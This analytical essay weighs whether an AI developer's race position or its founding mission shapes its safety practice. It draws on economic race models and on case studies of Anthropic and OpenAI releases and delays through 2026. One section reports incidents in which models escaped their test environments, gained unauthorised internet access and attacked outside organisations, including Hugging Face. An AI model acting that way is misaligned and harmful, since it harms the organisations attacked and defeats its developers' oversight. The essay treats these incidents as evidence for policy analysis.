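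If this view is right, fast followers would cut more corners than developers with no realistic chance of catching up. They would cut precautions that take time, such as long tests before release and staged access. Publishing a safety policy doesn't delay a release, so a company rushing to catch up can still have a good one.

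## The view that a close race erodes safety at every position

If a follower skips its tests, the leader may skip its own to stay in front. On this view, safety depends on how close together the developers are and how many of them could win. Being first improves a developer's safety only if second place is far behind, and a developer that leads by three weeks skips tests like everyone else. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the lead halves the safety level of both teams, which is consistent with this view.

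Unlike race position, a close race that affects all developers equally can't explain why one is more careful than another in the same month. If closeness took 10 points off the score of each of the eight invented developers, the mission firms would still average 14.5 points more than the others. But closeness can distort a comparison across months. If half the mission firms were graded during a close race and all the other firms during a calm one, the mission firms' average would fall by 5 points and the gap would shrink to 9.5.

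### Deploying a technology before understanding it

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that each want to be first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its current level.

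A version at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster with probability *δ*₀. A version one level below that limit is less likely to win but has a smaller disaster risk, *δ*₁. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity. A disaster means a loss of 1 for both states. A state below level 3 therefore has reason not to wait, because its rival may win first or deploy a version that causes a disaster.

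In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and the safer version has a 5% risk of disaster. The table shows what the states do at different values of *δ*₀, the risk of the most capable version they can build. Where the game has several equilibria, the table gives the one with the lowest overall risk.

| Risk of the most capable version | Leader (level 2) | Laggard (level 1) | Both at level 2 |
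|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 17% | Deploys it | Deploys it | Both deploy it |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | Both deploy it |
| Over about 20% | Waits | Waits | Both deploy the safer version |

The middle row supports this view most clearly. While one state is behind, it waits and the leader uses the safer version. Once the trailing state catches up, both deploy the most capable version, so the former leader accepts a risk of 17% to 20% per attempt instead of 5%. In the bottom row, both states are also more careful while one is behind.

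The table also shows how progress on safety can raise the overall chance of disaster. If research reduces the risk of the most capable version from 21% to 18%, tied states switch to it from a version with a 5% risk.

### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

At higher enmity the laggard may deploy at once, and then a tie can be safer than a gap. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow for two states tied at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each wins half the time and expects −*e*/2. Let *k* be the chance that one attempt with the safer version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. A state that tries it once has an expected payoff of −*δ*₁ − (1 − *k*)*e*/2, so trying is better than waiting when

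−*δ*₁ − (1 − *k*)*e*/2 > −*e*/2, which is the same as *ek* > 2*δ*₁.

In the example *k* is 0.5, so *ek* is 0.15 and 2*δ*₁ is 0.10. Tied states therefore don't wait for the safe technology.

A laggard at level 1 can build only one version, which has the larger risk *δ*₀ at that level of knowledge. If the laggard has no real hope of catching up, waiting is worth about −*e*, and an attempt is worthwhile roughly when *ek* > *δ*₀. This approximation ignores the chance that the leader causes a disaster, but it gives a threshold of 15% for the example, compared with about 17% in the full solution.

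Stafford and colleagues prove that three outcomes are possible when the safer version is safe enough, the riskier one is moderately risky, and progress is either very slow or very fast:

- If *ek* is at most 2*δ*₁, nobody deploys before level 3 and there is no risk.
- If *ek* is larger but below a further threshold, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
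- Above that threshold, the laggard deploys at once and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

Their numerical calculations give similar results under a wider range of conditions. So the model supports the close-race view only when the rivals can tolerate losing to each other or when the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning. A capable laggard that is desperate to win behaves as the previous view predicts. It may also frighten the leader into deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

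Stafford and colleagues have great powers in mind, though they mention competition between technology firms as a similar case. The central choice applies well to AI developers, who can also release a model now or study it for longer. The results also hold when the theoretical model is made more like an industry, either by including more than two players or by having a disaster harm only the player that caused it, as a failed product mostly harms the firm that sold it.

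The assumption of a single, final victory fits AI developers as badly here as in the Armstrong model. Developers can expect to race again, so losing a round corresponds to low enmity, which favours the close-race view. The exception would be a start-up that must win the next round to raise more money, because it resembles the desperate laggard.

With three players, closeness is harder to define. Stafford and colleagues found that at intermediate levels of enmity and technical performance, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. That is roughly the arrangement of autumn 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI level and the others some way behind. A researcher who measured only the gap between first and second place would have called it the most dangerous one.

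### When the leader races too

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

If the technology's risk is low, the model has an equilibrium in which both firms develop at full speed whatever their positions, even if one has a large lead. If the risk is high, that equilibrium disappears and a more careful one remains, in which a leader may pause and wait for safety research while the follower races to catch up.

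At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Suppose that joint progress at full speed raises each firm's profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at 60% of full speed. If two tied firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow about 6% a year, so racing gains them 4 percentage points. Both would prefer pacing if racing exposed them to a disaster risk of more than 4% a year. But they may race anyway because each expects the other to, so neither their positions nor their preferences determine how careful they are.

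Some executives have described their own situation this way. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as the starting point for a model in which each of two firms would stop for good if it knew the other would. Both may still continue until disaster if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, or if each thinks the other would probably never stop.

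The two chief executives' remarks are weak evidence that the closeness of the race prevents a pause. They promised restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met, and a firm with no intention of pausing could make the same promise without risk.

### Knowing how close the rival is

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) studies what happens when competitors, which can be firms or states, learn each other's capabilities. Unlike in the Armstrong model, a small advantage makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it, and the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster.

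In this model, players compete less when they learn that their rival is far ahead or behind, and cut corners when they learn that it is close. When a small advantage almost decides the race, the second effect is larger, so the race is more dangerous if everyone's capability is public than if players know only their own. When luck matters more, public information usually makes the race safer. Weaker players still take more risks than stronger ones, so position matters as well as closeness.

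A public capability index could therefore have opposite effects on different developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, less than a point apart on Epoch's index in September 2026, would learn that they could lose first place by spending a few weeks on testing. Meta and DeepSeek were about six months behind, so they would see that skipping those weeks wouldn't put them in front.

Secrecy could also make restraint harder to maintain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm has more reason to break mutual restraint if it can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Ignorance looks much better in the Armstrong model partly because each team chooses its safety level only once, so there is no restraint to break.

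### The number of competitors

A race can also be dangerous because it is crowded. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

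When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as others enter. The additional danger therefore doesn't come only from careless newcomers.

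When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 30, and otherwise gives the firm that builds it 10. Even a firm that is certain to win then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that drops out expects −12, because it still bears the risk and has no chance of the gain. If it stays and wins half the time, it expects 0.5 × 6 − 12 = −9. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would leave each at 0, but neither can bring that about by dropping out on its own.

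When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the same critical number. Below it, extra money or computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe because firms can increase safety as well as speed. Above it, the extra resources raise the risk. In a crowded race, then, rich companies may use their wealth to go faster rather than to be more cautious. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, also concludes that firms won't stop such a race unless they bear the cost of ruin themselves, and he calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

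Applying the critical number to frontier AI requires deciding which developers are in the race. The eight developers on Epoch's September 2026 list were within about six months of each other. The industry is crowded if all eight have a chance of reaching AGI first but small if only Anthropic and OpenAI do, and the same extra spending could have opposite effects on risk in the two cases.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of competition in a scenario where three labs each put half of their computing power into making models more capable. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of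 catastrophe falls to about 4%.

These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore doesn't show whether competition is really that strong. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, competition for the prize explained 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit, down from 65%. The rest of the difference arises because each lab counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

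In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided the danger from the whole industry doesn't grow with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

The models differ somewhat on what one cautious developer can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, if a company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down in response. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In either case, a developer's mission could still make it more careful than the rest of a dangerous industry.

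### Structural biologists

The best evidence that competition reduces care comes from research on scientists. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive in *Race to the Bottom* to test a model of scientific races. In the model, working longer on a structure improves it but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most.

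The data fit that prediction. Structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures deposited since the archive began in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Promising proteins might be harder to work with, which would lower quality without any race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists' promising structures should have lost just as much quality. They lost less, which suggests that the race caused at least part of the decline.

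This comparison partly supports the close-race view. Competition made the scientists' contested work worse, but less so where they had less to gain from winning. A close race might likewise harm safety more at a developer that depends on being first, and so could create differences between firms. However, the scientists differed in what their employers rewarded, so the result is better evidence about incentives than about founding missions. A developer with an admirable mission might still rely on releasing first to pay its staff and satisfy its investors.

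The study also doesn't show whether the scientists who were ahead rushed as much as those who were behind. A poor protein structure mainly wastes the time of later users, while a poorly tested AI model can do immediate damage that its developer may have to answer for.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed broadly similar unauthorised attacks by their own models during tests. If only companies behind in the race cut corners, one wouldn't expect such incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders.

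But the incidents are poor evidence of how careful each company was. Only a capable model can break out of a test environment, so developers with stronger models have more opportunity for such incidents. They may also run more tests in which something can go wrong. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 risky tests and one in 1,000 goes wrong, while another runs 1,000 and one in 200 goes wrong. The first has ten incidents and the second has five, even though each of the second developer's tests is five times as likely to go wrong.

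Detection also varies between developers. OpenAI discovered some cases of unauthorised internet access only when it reviewed past activity. A company that never looks may have a clean record, so a developer's absence from the list doesn't show that it was safer.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. In 2023, when OpenAI led by almost a year, its models were probably too weak to carry out such attacks. Since then the race has become closer and the models much stronger, so the number of incidents would probably have risen even if every developer had stayed as careful as before.

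Warnings that executives received before the incidents are better evidence, because they concern a choice about precautions. In September 2026 The New York Times published a report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees had written to top executives months before the incidents. According to the full text in DT Next, they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

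OpenAI was probably the public leader at the time, which would make this a case of a leader putting its schedule before precautions. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI's executives may have believed they were behind. The employees' account doesn't cover whether the executives thought they were ahead or behind, so it fits both the close-race view and the view that followers skimp on safety.

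This evidence also comes from one company, and mainly from people who were unhappy with it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously, though he acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices. OpenAI shelved a new model that September over security concerns, so a company in a close race can still delay a model.

There are signs that competition wasn't the only cause. Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first ignored their reports of other security flaws, including one that exposed employees' internal messages. Fixing that kind of flaw needn't delay a model's release. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, blamed both the company's very rapid growth and its focus on beating competitors.

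OpenAI's models were involved in about a dozen incidents, the largest known number at any developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, called this "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI. He accused the company of very bad security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. If he is right about OpenAI, pressure that all developers share can't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic was in the same close race, so the most useful comparison would be how its executives responded when staff asked for more time or better monitoring.

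## The view that mission matters more than race position

Anthropic reportedly granted one request from its safety staff for more time. According to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish summary of a Bloomberg article, staff raised an alarm days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the winter of 2024–25 because they feared the model could give detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Dario Amodei told them to take the time they needed, and the model turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic was behind in the race when it waited, since OpenAI was first on Epoch's index all that winter.

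People who think that mission matters more than race position would expect this. Their view makes two predictions:

- Developers in the same position differ in safety practice if their founding missions differ.
- A developer with a safety mission is about as careful when it is behind as when it is ahead.

In the formula from the invented example, *m* is then large and *p* is close to zero, at least for developers with a mission.

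Anthropic is the natural test case because it has a clear mission and has both led and followed in the race. Amodei and six other OpenAI employees founded it after he clashed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over safety and other issues, according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company's founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well. Three of Anthropic's decisions, from 2022, 2025 and 2026, bear on the second prediction. Testing the first requires comparing Anthropic with another developer.

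### The choice not to release Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained its first Claude model. Amodei worried that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it inside the company for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

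Anthropic's position in the race in 2022 depends heavily on the measure. According to TIME, it was the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier developers. But Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, so he may have believed he was ahead. Larger rivals could have had equally good private models, and one forum reader who replied to *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* wondered whether Claude had been ahead only of the public ones.

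If money and size are the right measure of race position, Anthropic's decision is good evidence for the mission view. Economic models of research races predict that a small firm with little to lose will gamble, and Anthropic didn't. The evidence is weaker if Amodei thought Anthropic had the best model, because he may also have thought it had time to spare.

The cost is uncertain too. The estimate of billions depends on the assumption that Claude would have done about as well as ChatGPT, but a company of 50 people might not have been able to serve millions of users. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

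TIME's account comes from a visit to Anthropic's headquarters and interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees. The interviewees knew what had happened, but they had reasons to present it favorably, since many people concerned about AI safety already saw the decision as proof of the company's sincerity. Former employees or emails from 2022 could confirm that safety was the reason, but not how much money Claude would have made.

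Anthropic may also have become less restrained as it grew. The same forum reader reported that an employee had said the company aimed to stay near the front of the race without leading, to avoid speeding it up. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which, according to TIME, was by some measures the most capable public model at the time. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders had led early investors and staff to expect only "second-best" models and never acknowledged the change.

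These are second-hand impressions of private conversations. If they are accurate, Anthropic's behaviour changed as its position improved, which counts against the second prediction. The change also doesn't fit the view that followers cut corners, because Anthropic was more reluctant to release its best model when the company was small than when it could take the lead.

A defender of the company could answer that its mission stayed the same and only the circumstances changed, because holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race that ChatGPT had already started. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the mission view harder to test, since a change in circumstances could explain almost any change in behaviour.

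### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was a follower on Epoch's index when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI had held first place since 16 April, and Anthropic had last held it more than eight months earlier.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to release more capable models only with stronger safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use it to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

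Safeguards of this kind lose customers because they also block harmless questions. Suppose people ask a model 10 million questions and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and blocks 0.5% of the others stops 99 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of the people asking the harmless ones would be biologists with a legitimate purpose, who could switch to a rival with a looser filter.

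The loss doesn't seem to have been large for Anthropic as a whole. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) gives the company's annualised revenue as 1.4 billion dollars in March 2025, 3 billion in May and nearly 4.5 billion in July. Revenue might have grown faster without the safeguards, but a company whose revenue rises by half in two months can afford to turn some customers away, even if it is second or third in capability.

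Anthropic also dropped a related promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those evaluations. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

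The decision on Opus 4 therefore gives the mission view only partial support. Anthropic accepted safeguards that annoyed some customers while a rival was ahead. Yet it also gave up preparatory work that would have taken staff time and perhaps delayed the model, as one would expect of a company in a hurry to catch up. Under its own policy, the alternative to activating ASL-3 was to withhold Opus 4, so the safeguards also allowed Anthropic to sell the model without breaking its promise.

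### The restriction of Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to a post Amodei published on X on 21 October. It didn't make them generally available until June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber-defence could use the models, which gave them time to secure their systems before attackers had similar tools.

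Anthropic was publicly behind OpenAI until Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index on 9 June, but Amodei privately believed the company was well ahead. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

A rough calculation from Epoch's figures suggests that Amodei's claim is plausible, but can't confirm it. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is about 4.7 points. Fable 5 led by 0.8 points in June. If Anthropic already had an equally good model in February, and OpenAI improved at the usual rate after that, releasing the model immediately would have given Anthropic a lead of about 5.5 points, or nearly five months. The February model was probably weaker than Fable 5, so the actual lead would have been smaller.

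In April, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #165*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction. The breach weakened the protection the restriction gave the public, but we can infer little from it about how much Anthropic was prepared to give up for that protection.

The main objection to using Mythos as evidence for the mission view is that Anthropic believed it was ahead when it waited. The view that a lead gives developers room to be cautious predicts the same decision. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its lead to work on safety and stops just before the second team would overtake it. Anthropic released its model while it could still take first place, by a margin of about three weeks.

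A supporter of the mission view could reply that a lead makes a long delay possible but doesn't explain why a company would choose one. Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos to everyone would have been much more economically rational, and a company that cared only about profit might have done so in February and used the extra four months to win customers. This is a fair point against the idea that position explains everything, but it doesn't support the second prediction, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have waited if it had thought OpenAI was ahead.

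The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Hindustan Times that the company's warnings create public fear that "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor". Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. A company spokeswoman said the precautions were necessary to stop adversaries from creating severe risks. They could be necessary and still benefit the company.

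### Amodei's nine costly decisions

Amodei's post listed nine decisions from the previous year, including the Mythos delay, that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. The table combines the parts of the post reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with Mowshowitz's summary of the rest.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | What people outside the company can check |
|---|---|---|
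| Supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and other state laws | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | Its public support, and what legislators remember |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Lost business in biomedical research | How often the filters block harmless questions |
| Delaying the general release of Mythos | Much of a lead of several months | When partners got access |
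| An essay in favour of letting the government block model releases | Intense criticism | The essay and the reactions to it |
| Its public stance in a dispute with the US Department of War | Possible serious damage to the company | Public statements and government records |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Conflict with suppliers it depends on | Its public support |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | The policy, but not the size of the sales |
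| Long reports and system cards | Staff time | The documents |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | Share records |

Only the biology filters, the Mythos delay and the reports are clearly safety practice, meaning what a developer does about the risks of its own models. Most of the other examples concern politics or customers. A company may lose political support in Washington over an essay about government powers, but the essay doesn't change how long the company tests a model.

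Outsiders can usually confirm that Anthropic did these things, but rarely what each one cost, because that depends on sales that never happened. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei also selected the nine examples, all of them occasions when Anthropic accepted a cost, and only the company knows how often it considered a precaution and decided against it.

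Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The company had said separately that safety work took up about 6% of its research computing during one sampled week in July. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

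The next sacrifice Amodei announced was also difficult to verify. On 30 November 2026 he said that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress equals about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, twice the lead that Fable 5 had in June.

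Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It does note, in Anthropic's favour, that the version of the prospectus filed on 26 October already said the company had "recently" delayed training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

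The timing of the delay matters for the second prediction, but "recently" could mean either October or the months just before it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI from July to September, then had the best model again with Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. If Anthropic chose the delay during its weak months, it made a substantial sacrifice while it was behind. If it chose the delay in October, it was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead.

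The stock market's reaction doesn't show whether the delay was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining a group of global indexes.

Outsiders can learn more when a company gives them access. That autumn, Anthropic invited researchers from METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that a company calling for a slowdown would not choose to publicise. A similar review of old release plans and training schedules could show whether Anthropic had intended to move sooner, and which risks it discussed before deciding to wait.

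### Nathan Calvin's criticism

Amodei wrote his post in reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. A few days earlier, someone had leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's first response, in which its head of federal affairs called the draft a translation of existing proposals into legislative language. Calvin thought this missed the point and asked what sort of company Anthropic was. He had a list of nine items of his own:

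- Four were about growth and speed: a team to design its own chips, 500 billion dollars in deals for computing power, heavy spending of that power on faster AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks.
- Two were about its rules. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause on its own, and it had written a second, weaker framework with nothing binding about the use of models inside the company.
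- The remaining three were a letter to Congress, a public comment and the draft bill. In the letter, Anthropic blamed incidents in which Claude hacked other organisations on a misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals. The comment was "you can't do safety from second place". The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

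Amodei conceded that the letter, the comment and the draft bill "could have been handled better", and he took responsibility for them. He defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility. He argued that the items about growth were ordinary business and came before his September call to slow the frontier. He maintained that his nine decisions far outweighed Calvin's nine.

There is no agreed way to weigh the two lists against each other. Whichever list is weightier, the mission view requires only that Anthropic would have behaved worse without its mission, or that a company without the mission does behave worse. Calvin's items about growth don't refute that, since any frontier developer buys chips and computing power. His items about rules are more damaging, because a founding mission ought to protect binding rules in particular, and Anthropic loosened its own as competition increased.

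The comment about second place contradicts the second prediction. If Anthropic's leaders believe that they can't make AI safe from second place, their mission gives them a reason to hurry when they fall behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a milder claim. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and competition for staff and customers makes others follow. He writes that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

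### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

If mission explains the Mythos restriction, a developer in a similar position without Anthropic's mission should have been less careful with a similar model. OpenAI had to decide how to release such a model in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

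| | Anthropic: Mythos-class models | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strong cyber capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready | "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework |
| What the company withheld | The whole model | The advanced cyber capabilities |
| Length | About four months, February to June 2026 | Two days from the classification to the start of the release; no fixed end for the cyber limits |
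| Who got access | A small group of cyber-defence partners | A small group of testers for the full cyber capabilities |
| Lead at the time | Several months in private, according to Amodei; behind OpenAI in public | 2 points over Claude Fable 5.1, or about seven weeks |

Anthropic's restriction was much broader than OpenAI's. Its ordinary customers couldn't use a Mythos-class model for any purpose for about four months, while OpenAI's customers could soon use Astra for almost everything except advanced cyber work. At first sight, this supports the prediction that a developer's mission affects its safety practice.

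The difference in their leads could also explain their decisions. If Amodei is right, Anthropic could wait four months and still be in front, but the same delay would have been more than twice as long as OpenAI's seven-week lead. OpenAI also made its decision about seven months after Anthropic first had a comparable model. By then, developers had better safeguards for separating dangerous cyber requests from ordinary ones, so OpenAI had less reason to withhold the whole model.

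By the autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic sold a general model to everyone and reserved their strongest cyber tools for approved customers. Both also accepted delays. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic disclosed its own training delay four weeks later. These similarities count against the first prediction if OpenAI is classed as a developer without a founding safety mission. But if its original promise to benefit humanity counts as such a mission, the mission view would predict the similarities, and the comparison tests very little.

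A third possibility is that OpenAI was careful partly because Anthropic had been. TIME notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Amodei claims that rivals take an interest in a practice once job candidates give it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. The order of events doesn't prove copying, and the claim about candidates is Amodei's own. But if he is right, comparing companies underestimates the effect of a mission. Suppose Anthropic's mission adds 10 points to its own safety score and its example adds 8 points to OpenAI's. Comparing the two would show a difference of 2 points, although both companies would be much less safe without the mission.

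## The view that mission and race position cannot be separated

Race position, like copying between companies, can make a mission's effect on safety practice hard to isolate. A mission can move a company forward or back in the race, and companies have also written safety rules that take race position into account. On this view, mission and position shape safety practice together, so there may be no single answer to which matters more.

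In the formula from the invented example, *m* would then differ between leaders and followers. The share of mission firms that lead, *s*₁, would partly result from their missions.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei's case for a "race to the top" starts from the premise that many actors can build powerful AI and that the risk depends on how they do it. A careful developer therefore has a reason to influence its rivals as well as to make its own models safe, and he thinks it can do so best from first place. One possible reason is that rivals can easily dismiss precautions taken by a company with weaker models. So a safety mission can be a reason to try to lead, and a company with one may compete as hard as a company that only wants profit. The two would be difficult to tell apart while the race is close. If either gained a comfortable lead, they should behave differently,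 because the company with the mission ought to use part of that lead to take precautions.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing for the lead makes its rivals race too, and that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is far from adequate. Since a company can also set an example from second or joint first place, he thinks the strategy is a poor bargain.

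Their disagreement is partly about how quickly a company's influence falls with its rank. Suppose rivals would copy ten of Anthropic's precautions if it led. If they would still copy eight when it was a close second, being first would add little and probably wouldn't justify a faster race. If they would copy only two, being first might justify one. The evidence on influence is mostly Amodei's account of what job candidates tell Anthropic's rivals, and this account may exaggerate Anthropic's influence. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, as thezvi points out, and give its rivals a false idea of what candidates care about.

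### How a mission can change a company's position

A mission that attracts staff can help a company advance, and Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice. But precautions take people, time and computing power that could have gone into better models.

In late 2026, Anthropic was moving well over 100 people from the teams that train and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It was also trying out a 14-day wait before using a newly trained, more capable model to improve later ones. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, two weeks of progress is about half a point. Each wait should set Anthropic back by less than that, because researchers can keep using the older models.

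OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a company can also accept such overhead without a mission.

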